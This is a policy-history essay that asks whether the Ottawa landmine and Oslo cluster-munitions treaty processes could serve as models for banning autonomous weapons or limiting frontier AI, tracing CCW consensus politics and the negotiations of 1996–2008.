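# Whether the Ottawa and Oslo Disarmament Processes Can Be Replicated for AI

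## Background: the two treaties and what repeating them would mean

In the Ottawa and Oslo Processes, groups of governments negotiated weapons bans without waiting for the largest military powers to agree. Canada launched the Ottawa Process in October 1996, and it led to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Norway launched the Oslo Process in 2006–2007, and it led to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter smaller bombs over an area. The governments behind both processes had first pressed for action in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which any member state can block a decision. When some states objected, the others negotiated outside the CCW.

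Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, have now reached a similar point. On 21 November 2026 the CCW's members ended a conference in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on them. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, the legal news service JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The members settled for two more years of drafting by experts and put off deciding whether the result will be binding. *An Agenda for Action* (2022), from the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch, had already urged states to give up on the CCW and take the landmine and cluster munitions negotiations as their model. Some advocates of international limits on the most capable AI systems look to the same negotiations. Whether these precedents can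 help either group depends on why they worked and which part of them a new campaign hopes to repeat.

### The CCW and its consensus rule

The CCW consists of a framework convention and separate agreements called protocols. The framework covers how states can join, review and add to the treaty, while the protocols contain all the rules about particular weapons. The treaty's purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Five protocols are in force. A state that joins must accept at least two of them and may decline the rest, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*, so the number of states bound differs from one weapon to the next. The counts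 below come from UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, which lists 128 parties to the convention itself.

| Protocol | Subject | Main rule | Parties, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (1980) | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect | Bans use | 121 |
| Amended II (1996) | Mines and booby traps | Restricts use; bans undetectable anti-personnel mines | 107 |
| III (1980) | Incendiary weapons | Bans their use against civilians | 117 |
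| IV (1995) | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Bans use and transfer | 111 |
| V (2003) | Unexploded and abandoned ordnance | Requires clearance and protection of civilians | 99 |

This structure lets CCW parties respond to new weapons without renegotiating the whole treaty. Under Article 8, any party may propose a protocol on a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have spent years trying to use that provision. The obstacle is that, in practice, every party must agree to a new protocol.

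Human Rights Watch cites a 2005 UN legal opinion that defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". In principle this is milder than unanimity, because a government that dislikes a proposal can say so and still let it pass by keeping quiet when the chair asks for objections. The practice works as long as most governments do this most of the time. Once a few of them object whenever a proposal touches their own arsenals, each member has a veto over procedure as well as substance. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda for a five-day expert meeting on autonomous weapons, saying its delegates could not travel to Geneva. The dispute took up two days, and the remaining three were held as informal sessions behind closed doors. Later that year Russia again held out alone at a meeting, and Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will complained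 that states were using consensus "as veto" (Acheson, 2022, *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*).

The CCW's written rules do not clearly require consensus. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, describes consensus as a tradition that began by accident. The delegates of 1980 adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote, and later meetings treated this as a precedent. Rule 34 of the review conference's procedure requires delegates to take decisions in accordance with Article 8. That article provides for adopting new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which returns to the question the 1980 delegates left open. The blog Disarmament Insight called this arrangement "somewhat circular" and found it as uncertain in 2011 as in 1980. A majority vote inside the CCW may therefore be legally possible,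 but members have continued to decide by consensus.

There is a good argument for negotiating by consensus, because a protocol that every military power accepts binds the states most likely to use the weapon. The CCW produced the 1995 ban on blinding lasers this way. In a paper on consensus in disarmament since 1978, UNODA (2026) describes the problem as balancing progress against the legitimacy a text has when nobody opposed it. The governments that left Geneva in 1996 and 2006 chose stronger treaties with fewer important signatories.

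### What the two treaties prohibit

The CCW's rules on landmines, in Amended Protocol II, allow anti-personnel mines if they destroy or deactivate themselves after a time, or if the army that laid them fences, marks and monitors the area. The 1997 treaty has no such exceptions. Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer them, or to help anyone else do so. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998), the definition covers any mine designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person, including "smart" mines with timers. It excludes mines that only a vehicle can set off. Amended Protocol II had covered mines "primarily" designed to be set off by people, and the negotiators of the 1997 treaty dropped that word to include dual-purpose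 mines. Parties must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear. They may keep a small number of mines for training deminers. The treaty permits no reservations, so a government cannot join and exempt itself from a clause. It can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months run out, it remains bound until the war ends. The treaty relies mainly on annual reports to check compliance. If one party suspects another of a violation, the parties can decide by majority vote to send a fact-finding team of up to nine experts.

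The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) repeats the landmine treaty's central prohibition almost word for word and applies it to a weapon that was harder to define. It defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition that disperses or releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. One exception covers weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivating feature. The negotiators exempted these weapons because they avoid the wide-area effects and unexploded remains that made cluster munitions notorious. But one of the features required for the exemption, a sensor that finds the target without a person choosing it, is close to what campaigners now want to restrict. Parties have eight years to destroy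 stocks and ten to clear contaminated land, with extensions available for both. The convention also goes further than the landmine treaty on helping victims. The earlier treaty calls for help from states "in a position to do so", while the 2008 text obliges each party to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to victims in areas under its control.

The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

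### Humanitarian disarmament and the spread of norms

Both treaties belong to what their supporters call humanitarian disarmament, which means banning or restricting weapons because of the harm they do to people. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) describes it as putting the reduction of suffering above the interests of individual countries. The older tradition of arms control aims instead to keep rivals in balance. A treaty that caps two countries' missiles is worth little to either if the other stays out, but a landmine treaty can start with whichever governments are willing, because each mine an army does not lay is one fewer that a farmer might step on. The evidence of surgeons, deminers and survivors therefore counts for as much in the negotiations as that of generals.

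In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how such rules spread. They defined a norm as a shared standard of appropriate behaviour and divided its life into three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people or organisations committed to a new standard) try to persuade governments one at a time. If enough governments agree, a cascade begins, in which others adopt the norm largely for the sake of their reputation and standing among their peers. In the final stage, internalisation, compliance has become habit and hardly anyone argues about the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that cascades rarely start before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. They added that some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, and that which states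 are critical depends on the issue. People who quote the one-third figure often leave out this condition.

JURIST reported that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in November 2026 that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64, so the number of states is no longer the difficulty. But being open to negotiation is a much smaller commitment than giving up a weapon, and the two most prominent opponents of a mandate are among the countries developing these weapons. The one-third figure is also a rough pattern drawn from past norms, and passing it does not guarantee that a campaign will succeed.

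### Two different targets in AI

"A ban for AI" can refer to two proposals with little in common, one of which concerns autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines these as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention, and treats them as already in use and spreading. They are weapons of war, the CCW has discussed them for years, and the organisations campaigning against them include veterans of the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns. But autonomy is a way of operating many kinds of object, so an inspector can't pick it up and count it like a landmine, and the same drone may attack under an operator's control in the morning and without it in the afternoon.

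Most proposals for a treaty therefore use a two-tier approach, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Human Rights Watch wants to ban systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and systems that target people, and to require such control over all others. Meaningful human control means, roughly, that people understand a weapon well enough, and have enough influence over it, to answer for its use of force. How much understanding and influence this requires is still disputed.

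The other proposal concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and in its strongest form superintelligence, AI that would exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Companies build frontier systems mainly for civilian customers. Limiting them would require a government to hold back an industry that it may be counting on for growth as well as military strength, whereas a weapons ban requires a defence ministry to give up one tool among many. By the mid-1990s the ICRC had field data on thousands of people maimed by mines, but the case against superintelligence rests on a forecast about systems that nobody has yet built. Campaigners therefore have no victims' testimony to present, though a ban may still be possible, since the CCW banned blinding lasers before any army had brought them into general use.

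They also have no deadlocked forum to leave, because the CCW can make protocols only on conventional weapons, which excludes general-purpose language models.

### Procedure, text and effect

Replicating the Ottawa and Oslo Processes could mean repeating the procedure, producing the same kind of treaty text, or reproducing that text's effect on the world. Whether replication is possible may well depend on which of these is meant.

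The procedure starts with a forum shift, moving a negotiation from one institution to another to escape a veto. Human Rights Watch attributes its success to a common purpose, decisions by vote, firm deadlines, and the inclusion of civil society and survivors alongside a wide range of states. The condition of entry probably did more than the voting rule, which gets the most attention because it is the obvious contrast with Geneva. Both final conferences allowed two-thirds of the participants to decide matters of substance, but neither ever used that rule. To take full part, a government had to endorse a declaration committing it to negotiate a ban, so most governments that would have voted against one stayed away or sat as observers. Any group of states is free to organise itself like this on any subject, but it needs a champion state, a government prepared to host, fund and lead the negotiation,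 as Canada and Norway did.

A treaty text like those of 1997 and 2008 would be harder to write for AI. Both treaties name a type of weapon, forbid it in all circumstances and allow no reservations. A soldier or a journalist can usually recognise a violation, but this depends on a definition that separates the banned weapon from similar ones. A ban on autonomous weapons would define them by the relation between an operator and a machine. The drafters of a ban on superintelligence would have to identify the forbidden system from its precursors, before it existed.

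The treaties' effect is to change states' behaviour in two ways. Members destroy their stocks and stop using the weapon because they have promised to. States outside the treaty may also hold back because of stigma, the damage to a state's reputation from being seen to use the weapon. A successful negotiation does not guarantee either change. In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons through a conference of the UN General Assembly. Its prohibition is as absolute as the landmine treaty's, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

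The value of a treaty with only partial effect depends on the danger it addresses. If half the world's armies renounce landmines, fewer people lose their legs, whatever the other half does. A partial treaty on autonomous weapons could also do some good, although a government that expects to face such weapons in battle will find restraint riskier. A partial ban on superintelligence may not help at all, because the catastrophe that advocates of a ban fear could come from a single developer succeeding. The leading developers are in the United States and China, and a treaty among the other 191 members of the UN would leave both countries free to continue.

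## Landmines: how Canada and the campaign left the Geneva talks, 1992 to 1997

### The campaign and its evidence

The case for banning landmines began with hospital records. In 1989 and 1990 the ICRC studied mine injuries at the hospitals it ran along the Thai-Cambodian and Afghan-Pakistani borders. Mine victims needed more operations, more blood and longer stays than people injured by most other weapons, and then artificial limbs for life, according to *Commemorating the 20th Anniversary of the Negotiation, Adoption and Signing* (2017), a history by the treaty's secretariat, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit. In 1991 the Asian division of Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights published a report on what mines were doing to civilians in Cambodia. In 1992 they joined Handicap International, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group and the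 Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation to launch the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, with Jody Williams as coordinator.

The campaign had no central office. Williams (1999) says in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* that each member group chose the work that suited it, and that every joint meeting had to end with a plan of action. She adds that the coalition relied mostly on fax and telephone until well into 1996, contrary to the legend that e-mail built it. By mid-1997 the campaign had more than 1,000 member organisations in 54 countries. It had authority with governments because its members treated the injured, cleared mines and resettled refugees, and often knew more about the problem than the diplomats they were lobbying.

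The ICRC stayed outside the coalition but also called for a total ban, in February 1994. The next year it opened its first public advocacy campaign, which had a potential audience of over 700 million people, according to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*. The ICRC's neutrality kept it from attacking governments by name, as the coalition could, but it could talk to serving officers who would not have met with a campaigner. In 1996 two Americans injured by mines, Ken Rutherford and Jerry White, founded the Landmine Survivors Network so that survivors could speak for themselves in the negotiations. They accompanied Diana, Princess of Wales, to Bosnia in August 1997, seven months after her visit to Angola had put mine victims on front pages around the world.

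The global figures were less reliable than the hospital data. Most speakers used an estimate of about 2,000 casualties a month from a 1994 US State Department report. At the final negotiations, Finland's delegation challenged the widely used statistics on the spread of mines.

While it worked towards a treaty, the campaign also pressed governments to act on their own. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines for a year in 1992 and then extended the moratorium, largely through the efforts of Senator Patrick Leahy. France announced in 1993 that it would not export them, and in 1995 Belgium became the first country to outlaw their use, production and transfer. The journalist Jim Wurst reported in *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* that by the summer of 1997 the campaign counted more than 50 countries with export moratoria and 30 that had banned or suspended use. Governments that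 had already given up their mines had little to lose from a treaty and some reason to want their neighbours bound by one.

### Were mines useful?

Defence ministries were the main obstacle. In January 1994 the ICRC brought together military experts from national armies, who agreed unanimously that landmines were a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. They blamed the civilian casualties on irregular forces. The ICRC then commissioned a study to check their view against the historical record.

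The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), written mainly by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the UN on mine clearance, considered 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. Minefields are meant to slow attackers while defenders watch and fire on anyone trying to cross, but armies seldom had the time or troops to do this, and they rarely mapped their mines properly. Infantry sometimes walked through minefields and accepted the losses. Mines also killed soldiers of the army that laid them and restricted its movements. According to the study, mines had marginal tactical value under demanding conditions, chiefly a short war between disciplined armies along a fairly static front, with enough resources to mark and monitor the minefields.

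Eight officers adopted these conclusions at a meeting in February 1996, and by August 1997 the conclusions had 55 endorsements from 19 countries. Twelve of the 55 endorsers were Peruvian, and none were from the United States, Russia or China. The study used only open sources, and its sponsor had already decided that mines should be banned. But the ICRC could find no military study that tested the opposite view against experience, so the armies had apparently never checked the doctrine they were defending.

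American officers disagreed. In April 1996, 15 retired commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, and former commanders of US forces in Korea, published an open letter saying that anti-personnel mines were "not essential" and that a ban would not endanger US forces. The following year Human Rights Watch used the US Army's archives to argue that mines were not essential to the defence of South Korea either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*, the Pentagon replied that a million North Korean troops faced the border, and that mines would slow an invasion until other weapons could be used. The ICRC study's general finding did not settle the Korean case, because the Korean border probably came closer than any other mined area to the conditions under which the study found that mines had some value.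 The front there had been static for decades, and the minefields were marked.

A second disagreement concerned "smart" mines. President Clinton said that thousands had been tested and all had self-destructed on schedule except one, which was an hour late. The ICRC's experts doubted that the mechanisms would always be so reliable, and they had other objections that good test results do not answer. A smart mine is as dangerous as any other until its timer runs out, nobody can fence off mines scattered from aircraft, and in a long war an army may mine the same ground many times. The dispute has revived now that five members have given notice of withdrawal. In *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, ICRC specialists Tollefsen and Evans argue that changes in technology and warfare have made the weapon even less relevant.

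### The review of the CCW and the meetings beside it

France requested the conference that reviewed the CCW's landmine rules. It met in Vienna in autumn 1995 and in Geneva in January and April to May 1996. It produced Amended Protocol II, which tightened the rules and extended them to civil wars but did not ban anti-personnel mines outright. Naidoo and McMillin (1997), in *Towards Ottawa*, pointed out that rules about when and how to use a mine treat its use as legitimate. Armies would also struggle to follow such complicated rules in battle, and any state that kept a stockpile could still sell the permitted types.

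More than 40 governments supported a ban by the time the conference closed on 3 May 1996, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) by Maslen and Herby, who later belonged to the ICRC's delegation at the final negotiations. Wurst reported that only four had backed ban language during the conference. Both figures could be right if most supporters saw no point in proposing a text that others would veto.

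On 19 January 1996, months before the Geneva review conference failed, eight governments (Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland) started meeting with the campaign and the ICRC to discuss a separate diplomatic track, according to Kirkey's *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process*. These first meetings felt tentative, and some campaigners feared that governments would take over their cause and water it down. At the third meeting, as the review conference was ending with a weak result, Canada offered to host a strategy meeting of states in favour of a ban, so the separate track already had a host and the beginnings of a membership when the Geneva talks finished.

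### From Ottawa to Oslo in eleven months

The Ottawa meeting of October 1996 went roughly as planned until its last hour. Fifty states were full participants, including the United States, France and Britain, and they agreed to a declaration calling for a legally binding ban at the earliest possible date. Then Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, used his closing speech to invite every government back to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign the treaty, though no draft existed. Campaigners gave him a standing ovation, while diplomats questioned the wisdom of moving so fast, according to *The Ottawa Process*, a paper on lessons for campaigners. Williams recalled that even the governments most committed to a ban were "horrified". The heads of the UN and the ICRC endorsed the invitation at once, and Axworthy said twenty years later that it had been a well-thought-out strategy.

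Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, introduced by the United States, urging states to conclude a ban as soon as possible. The vote was 155 to none with 10 abstentions, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*, though other accounts differ by a vote or two. The resolution did not say where states should negotiate, so supporters of both Ottawa and Geneva could cite it. The attendance figures below come from Maslen and Herby, except those for Oslo, which Velin took from the conference lists for *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997). The signature count comes from the Implementation Support Unit.

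| Meeting | Date | States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 3–5 October 1996 | 50, plus 24 observers | Declaration for a ban; Axworthy's invitation |
| Vienna | 12–14 February 1997 | 111 | Comments on Austria's first draft |
| Bonn | 24–25 April 1997 | 121 | Debate on verification, without agreement |
| Brussels | 24–27 June 1997 | 156 | 97 states sign a declaration committing them to a ban |
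| Oslo | 1–18 September 1997 | 90, plus 32 observers | Treaty text adopted |
| Ottawa | 3–4 December 1997 | 122 signatories | Treaty opened for signature |

The early meetings settled much of the text. Opinion at the Vienna meeting was about evenly divided over whether to keep the word "primarily" in the definition of an anti-personnel mine. In the following months the most active governments turned against the word, and Austria's second draft left it out. Germany hosted the Bonn meeting because it wanted inspections like those in arms control treaties. Mexico led the resistance, arguing that detailed verification was impractical and out of place in a humanitarian treaty. The two sides compromised on annual reports and fact-finding missions.

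Between these conferences, supporters held regional ones. African governments met near Johannesburg in May 1997, and South Africa destroyed more than 5,000 of its own mines for the occasion. Other governments met in Turkmenistan, Manila and the Pacific region around Sydney to hear from campaigners, the ICRC or both.

### How the design worked

Supporters gradually tightened the conditions for taking part. The October 1996 declaration was loose enough for Finland and Iran to join as full participants, although both later attended the Oslo negotiations only as observers. To negotiate at Oslo, a government first had to endorse the Brussels Declaration, which named a comprehensive ban as an essential element of the treaty. As a result, the delegates only had to settle the terms of the ban.

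The deadline put pressure on governments that had declared support for a ban but might otherwise have done nothing more. It also kept the issue from moving to the Conference on Disarmament, a 61-member negotiating body in Geneva that decides by consensus. The United States and Russia favoured holding talks there, as did France and Britain, as a parallel track. The Conference could not agree on an agenda throughout 1997. In June it appointed an Australian ambassador to consult on a possible mandate for landmine talks, and in August he announced that nothing would happen until the outcome of the Ottawa Process was clear. Sources close to Canada told Velin that Canada wanted this result, although Canadian diplomats spoke in favour of taking up mines at the Conference, without naming a date.

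A core group of about ten governments did most of the work on the treaty, including Canada, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. They shared the tasks and the costs of hosting. Because the group included mine-affected and developing countries, it was hard to dismiss the treaty as a project of rich states with no need for mines. Austria kept control of the draft and issued three complete versions in about six months, so delegates arrived in Oslo with a full text to amend.

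This made the two-thirds rule matter even though it was never used. Anyone who wanted to change the Austrian text needed that majority, so a minority of just over a third could protect it. Velin's list of participants includes 26 African states, most of them determined to have a ban without exceptions. With 90 states voting, 31 could defeat an amendment, so the African states needed only five allies. Under consensus, by contrast, a single government can block a strong rule. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, judged what the majority wanted and moved on, and the conference finished in less than its scheduled three weeks.

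Campaigners and the ICRC attended the negotiations as observers with the right to speak. At least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) also included someone from a non-governmental organisation in their delegations, and some of these people negotiated the article on assistance as diplomats. This access influenced the treaty. When governments objected that heavily mined countries could never clear their land in ten years, the ICRC suggested keeping the deadline but letting those countries apply for extensions, and the conference agreed. The campaign secured the reference to victims' social and economic reintegration, but failed to get other provisions it wanted, including a fixed limit on the number of mines that states may keep for training.

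### How France and Britain came over

France and Britain, which had both produced mines, changed their policies in stages. At the first Ottawa conference, France turned its moratorium on production and trade into a ban, "except in cases of absolute necessity", according to the G8 Research Group's *Compliance Study*. On 7 May 1997, the French, German and British foreign ministers jointly promised to work to conclude a treaty quickly.

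Britain changed its position after an election. The Conservative government had banned exports but kept the option of retaining some mines and importing smart ones. Two weeks after the joint declaration, the new Labour government banned manufacture and trade, suspended use, and promised to destroy all stocks by 2005. It said this fulfilled a manifesto pledge. The announcement, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *New UK Landmines Policy* (1997) reprints in full, still allowed British forces to use mines in "exceptional circumstances" if ministers reported it to Parliament. The Independent attributed that clause to pressure from the service chiefs. The Irish Times' *Total landmine ban comes into force as Diana tribute* reported that the government dropped the clause in 1998, in the week that Parliament approved the treaty.

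Both countries signed the Brussels Declaration, as did every other member of NATO except the United States, Greece and Turkey. An exception in national policy seems to have helped them join the process, because it reassured their armed forces while ministers committed themselves in public. The treaty then removed that exception. The timing was also lucky, since the British election fell seven weeks before the Brussels meeting.

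### The American demands at Oslo

The Clinton administration had decided in January 1997 to pursue a ban only in the Conference on Disarmament. Ralph Earle, a senior US arms control official, told the conference in July that more than half of its members had stayed out of the Brussels Declaration, and that these countries accounted for half or more of the world's historical use and production of mines. This was a serious objection, because a treaty without them would leave the sources of supply untouched. Russia's UN ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, had gone further and called an agreement without the major producers "senseless". But negotiations had not started in the conference, the forum both governments preferred. On 18 August the United States announced that it would go to Oslo after all.

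It brought a long list of changes, which Leklem, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, and the Institute for Policy Studies set out:

- an exception for mines in Korea
- a definition that would permit US anti-tank systems containing anti-personnel mines
- a delay, either until most producers and users had ratified or through an option to defer parts of the treaty for nine years
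- a right to leave the treaty, which Velin describes as a right to withdraw if attacked
- permission to sign with reservations
- stronger verification

In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) explained that the United States wanted an exception for Korea because its 37,000 troops there and their South Korean allies faced an army of a million only 27 miles from Seoul. He said the mines lay in marked fields where no civilians lived. Other delegations discussed the exception at length and rejected it. Any country with a tense border could have asked for the same, and some were already trying. Venezuela, for example, wanted to keep the right to use mines when its security was gravely threatened.

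The dispute over anti-tank systems was more technical. The treaty permits an anti-vehicle mine with an anti-handling device, which sets the mine off if someone tampers with it. The American system scattered separate anti-personnel mines around the anti-tank ones to keep soldiers from removing them. US negotiators proposed to count these as anti-handling devices if they lay "near" an anti-tank mine. Nobody could define "near", and one negotiator compared the idea to painting the word "dog" on a cow. Clinton complained that the treaty allowed other countries' devices and banned America's. He had a point about the inconsistency, and the campaign had also criticised the exemption as a danger to civilians. But the campaign wanted the treaty to ban more of these devices, and the American amendment would have widened the exemption.

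The two sides came closest to agreement over delaying the treaty's obligations. Japan favoured a grace period, and delegates considered letting any state postpone them for a set time, but the United States did not think the version on offer was enough for it to join early. Near the end, Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton late at night to discuss dropping every American demand except a long deferral. The campaign and the firmest governments denounced the idea. The conference gave the Americans 24 more hours to find support. They failed, and on 17 September they withdrew their proposals and Clinton announced that he would not sign.

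Delegates who wanted to compromise believed that an American signature would strengthen the treaty. Most of the others doubted that it was worth the concessions. Velin reported them saying in the corridors that Russia and China would refuse any clear ban anyway, so a weaker text would win over one great power at most. Some also suspected that the United States was not ready to sign anything, since its basic position had hardly changed in eighteen months. Clinton disputed this, saying that the Joint Chiefs had modified their position three times. He also announced that the United States would develop alternatives to anti-personnel mines, so that it could stop using them everywhere except Korea by 2003 and have replacements for Korea ready by 2006.

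The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September without the United States, its most powerful participant. On 3 and 4 December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa, a figure that *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (1998) confirms, although Maslen and Herby, and also Williams, give 121. Only 90 states had taken full part at Oslo, including the United States, which did not sign, so at least 33 of the signatories had not helped to negotiate the final text. Burkina Faso became the fortieth state to ratify the treaty the next year, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999.

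## Cluster munitions: how Norway repeated the method, 2006 to 2008

### The weapon and the war in Lebanon

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or artillery shells that scatter smaller explosives called submunitions. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) records that one French shell, the F.1 "Ogre", scattered 63 of them over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres. The weapon endangers civilians during an attack because it covers so much ground, and afterwards because some submunitions fail to explode and lie in fields and gardens like mines. The book is the fullest account of how governments came to ban cluster munitions, but it is an insider's account. Borrie, a UN disarmament researcher, took part in the talks and had urged governments to be ready to leave the CCW, and Norway paid for the book.

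Israel's 34-day war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006 made cluster munitions an urgent issue. In the last three days, Israeli forces fired huge numbers of submunitions into southern Lebanon, just before the displaced population came home for the harvest. Some of the bombs had warranties that expired in the 1970s. Over the next two years, submunitions caused 215 of the 261 civilian casualties from unexploded ordnance recorded there. Fourteen members of the clearance teams died.

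But the newer weapons failed too, which mattered more to the diplomacy. For years governments had discussed making cluster munitions safer by fitting each submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, meant to blow it up if it did not explode on landing. Britain and Norway both held versions of the M-85, an Israeli submunition with such a mechanism, and regarded it as a solution. Deminers in Lebanon were now finding large numbers of unexploded M-85s.

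### Norway leaves the CCW

Norway's new coalition government had promised international action on cluster munitions in October 2005, before the war. In February 2006, Belgium became the first country to ban them. Steffen Kongstad, the Norwegian diplomat in charge, had learned from the Ottawa Process that he would need a core group of committed governments and a campaign that could pressure the others. He spent much of 2006 looking for both at small private meetings in London and Geneva.

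At the CCW, the Australian lawyer Timothy McCormack had concluded in a report that existing law was adequate if states applied it properly. Britain took this to mean that cluster munitions needed no new rules. When delegates met two weeks after the Lebanon ceasefire, few of their opening statements mentioned the war. Then Chris Clark, who ran the UN's clearance operation in southern Lebanon, showed them slides of submunitions hanging from trees and lying inside houses. Borrie reports that several governments which had wanted only to make the weapons more reliable began to doubt that this would be enough.

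The CCW's review conference opened on 7 November 2006. Six states proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, and on the last day Sweden read out a declaration on behalf of 25 states, less than a quarter of the CCW's members. They called for a prohibition on using cluster munitions near concentrations of civilians, and on possessing those that were seriously hazardous because, for example, they were unreliable or inaccurate, but they did not call for a total ban. The conference instead adopted a British text, worked out with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, that provided for one more meeting of experts to discuss how existing law applied.

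Norway had expected this result and had kept its name off the six-state proposal to avoid being tied to a CCW process. On the second-to-last day, its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that Norway would host a conference to start work on a ban. The American delegation said it was disappointed. The British, who had just put together a compromise in less than five days, were angry.

### From Oslo to Dublin

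Norway hoped about 30 governments would come to Oslo in February 2007, and 49 did. It does not seem to have invited the United States, but it wanted Britain there, partly because other NATO members would then feel safer about attending. The conference had to produce a commitment that both owners of cluster munitions and supporters of a total ban could accept. The Oslo Declaration committed its signatories to finish, by the end of 2008, a ban on cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". Germany wanted a definition in the text, but Kongstad refused to settle one so early. Each government could therefore sign believing that its own weapons were acceptable, and 46 endorsed the declaration. Japan, Poland and Romania did not.

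The attendance figures below come from Borrie for Oslo and Wellington, the United Nations for Lima and Vienna, and Human Rights Watch for Dublin.

| Meeting | Date | States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 22–23 February 2007 | 49 | 46 commit to a treaty by the end of 2008 |
| Lima | 23–25 May 2007 | 67 | First discussion text |
| Vienna | 5–7 December 2007 | 138 | Debate on a text banning all cluster munitions, with exclusions left blank |
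| Wellington | 18–22 February 2008 | 122 | Draft treaty goes to Dublin unchanged |
| Dublin | 19–30 May 2008 | 107 | Treaty adopted without a vote |

Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru steered the process. As more states joined, the share of developing countries grew, and most of these owned no cluster munitions and saw no need for them. Twenty-two countries harmed by the weapon met in Belgrade in October 2007, where survivors addressed the delegates. About 15 richer states, mostly American allies, formed a bloc that called itself the "like-minded". They wanted exceptions for certain weapons, a transition period when they could keep using banned ones, and protection for joint operations with the United States.

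The two groups clashed in Wellington. As in the Ottawa Process, governments had to endorse a declaration before they could negotiate the final text, and the rules might require a two-thirds vote to change the draft. The like-minded therefore tried to get their amendments in early. British diplomats privately called their tactic "shock and recover", meaning that they would create a sense of crisis and then settle. But Lebanon led a delegation of about 30 developing and affected countries to ask the chairman, Don MacKay of New Zealand, not to give way. He left the draft unchanged and attached the rival proposals, from 20 countries, in a separate compendium. Eighty-two states endorsed the declaration that day, and the total reached 111 before Dublin. The like-minded complained about the procedure but signed the declaration, because otherwise they would have had no say in the treaty.

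### Defining the weapon

For most of the Oslo Process, states had no agreed definition of the weapons they intended to ban, which makes it the nearest precedent for a treaty on AI. There were two competing approaches to defining them. The first was to divide cluster munitions into good and bad types and ban the bad ones. A German proposal of 2007, for example, would have treated a weapon as reliable if no more than one per cent of its submunitions failed. The second was to define the whole category broadly, ban it, and make any state that wanted an exclusion argue for it.

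The second method won in Vienna, largely because of how the core group laid out its draft. The draft banned every munition that releases explosive submunitions, then added "It does not mean the following" above three blank entries, (a), (b) and (c). A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to persuade the others to list it there as an exception.

At the same conference, Norway's defence research institute, the explosives expert Colin King and Norwegian People's Aid, which was clearing land in Lebanon, published a study of the M-85. It compared the Norwegian army's test results with what deminers had found at sites in southern Lebanon. The failure rate in combat was about ten per cent, ten times the standard that the weapon's supporters relied on. Earlier that year, Switzerland had struggled to defend the reliability of its own M-85s at an ICRC meeting, where a Swiss official eventually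 said that it trusted them because they had been assembled in Switzerland.

Percentage failure rates were also a poor measure of danger, because the number of submunitions was so large. The Pentagon had set its own limit of one per cent in 2001, then waived it for a rocket carrying 404 submunitions, allowing four per cent to fail at some ranges. At that rate, one rocket leaves about 16 duds and a volley of twelve leaves more than 190.

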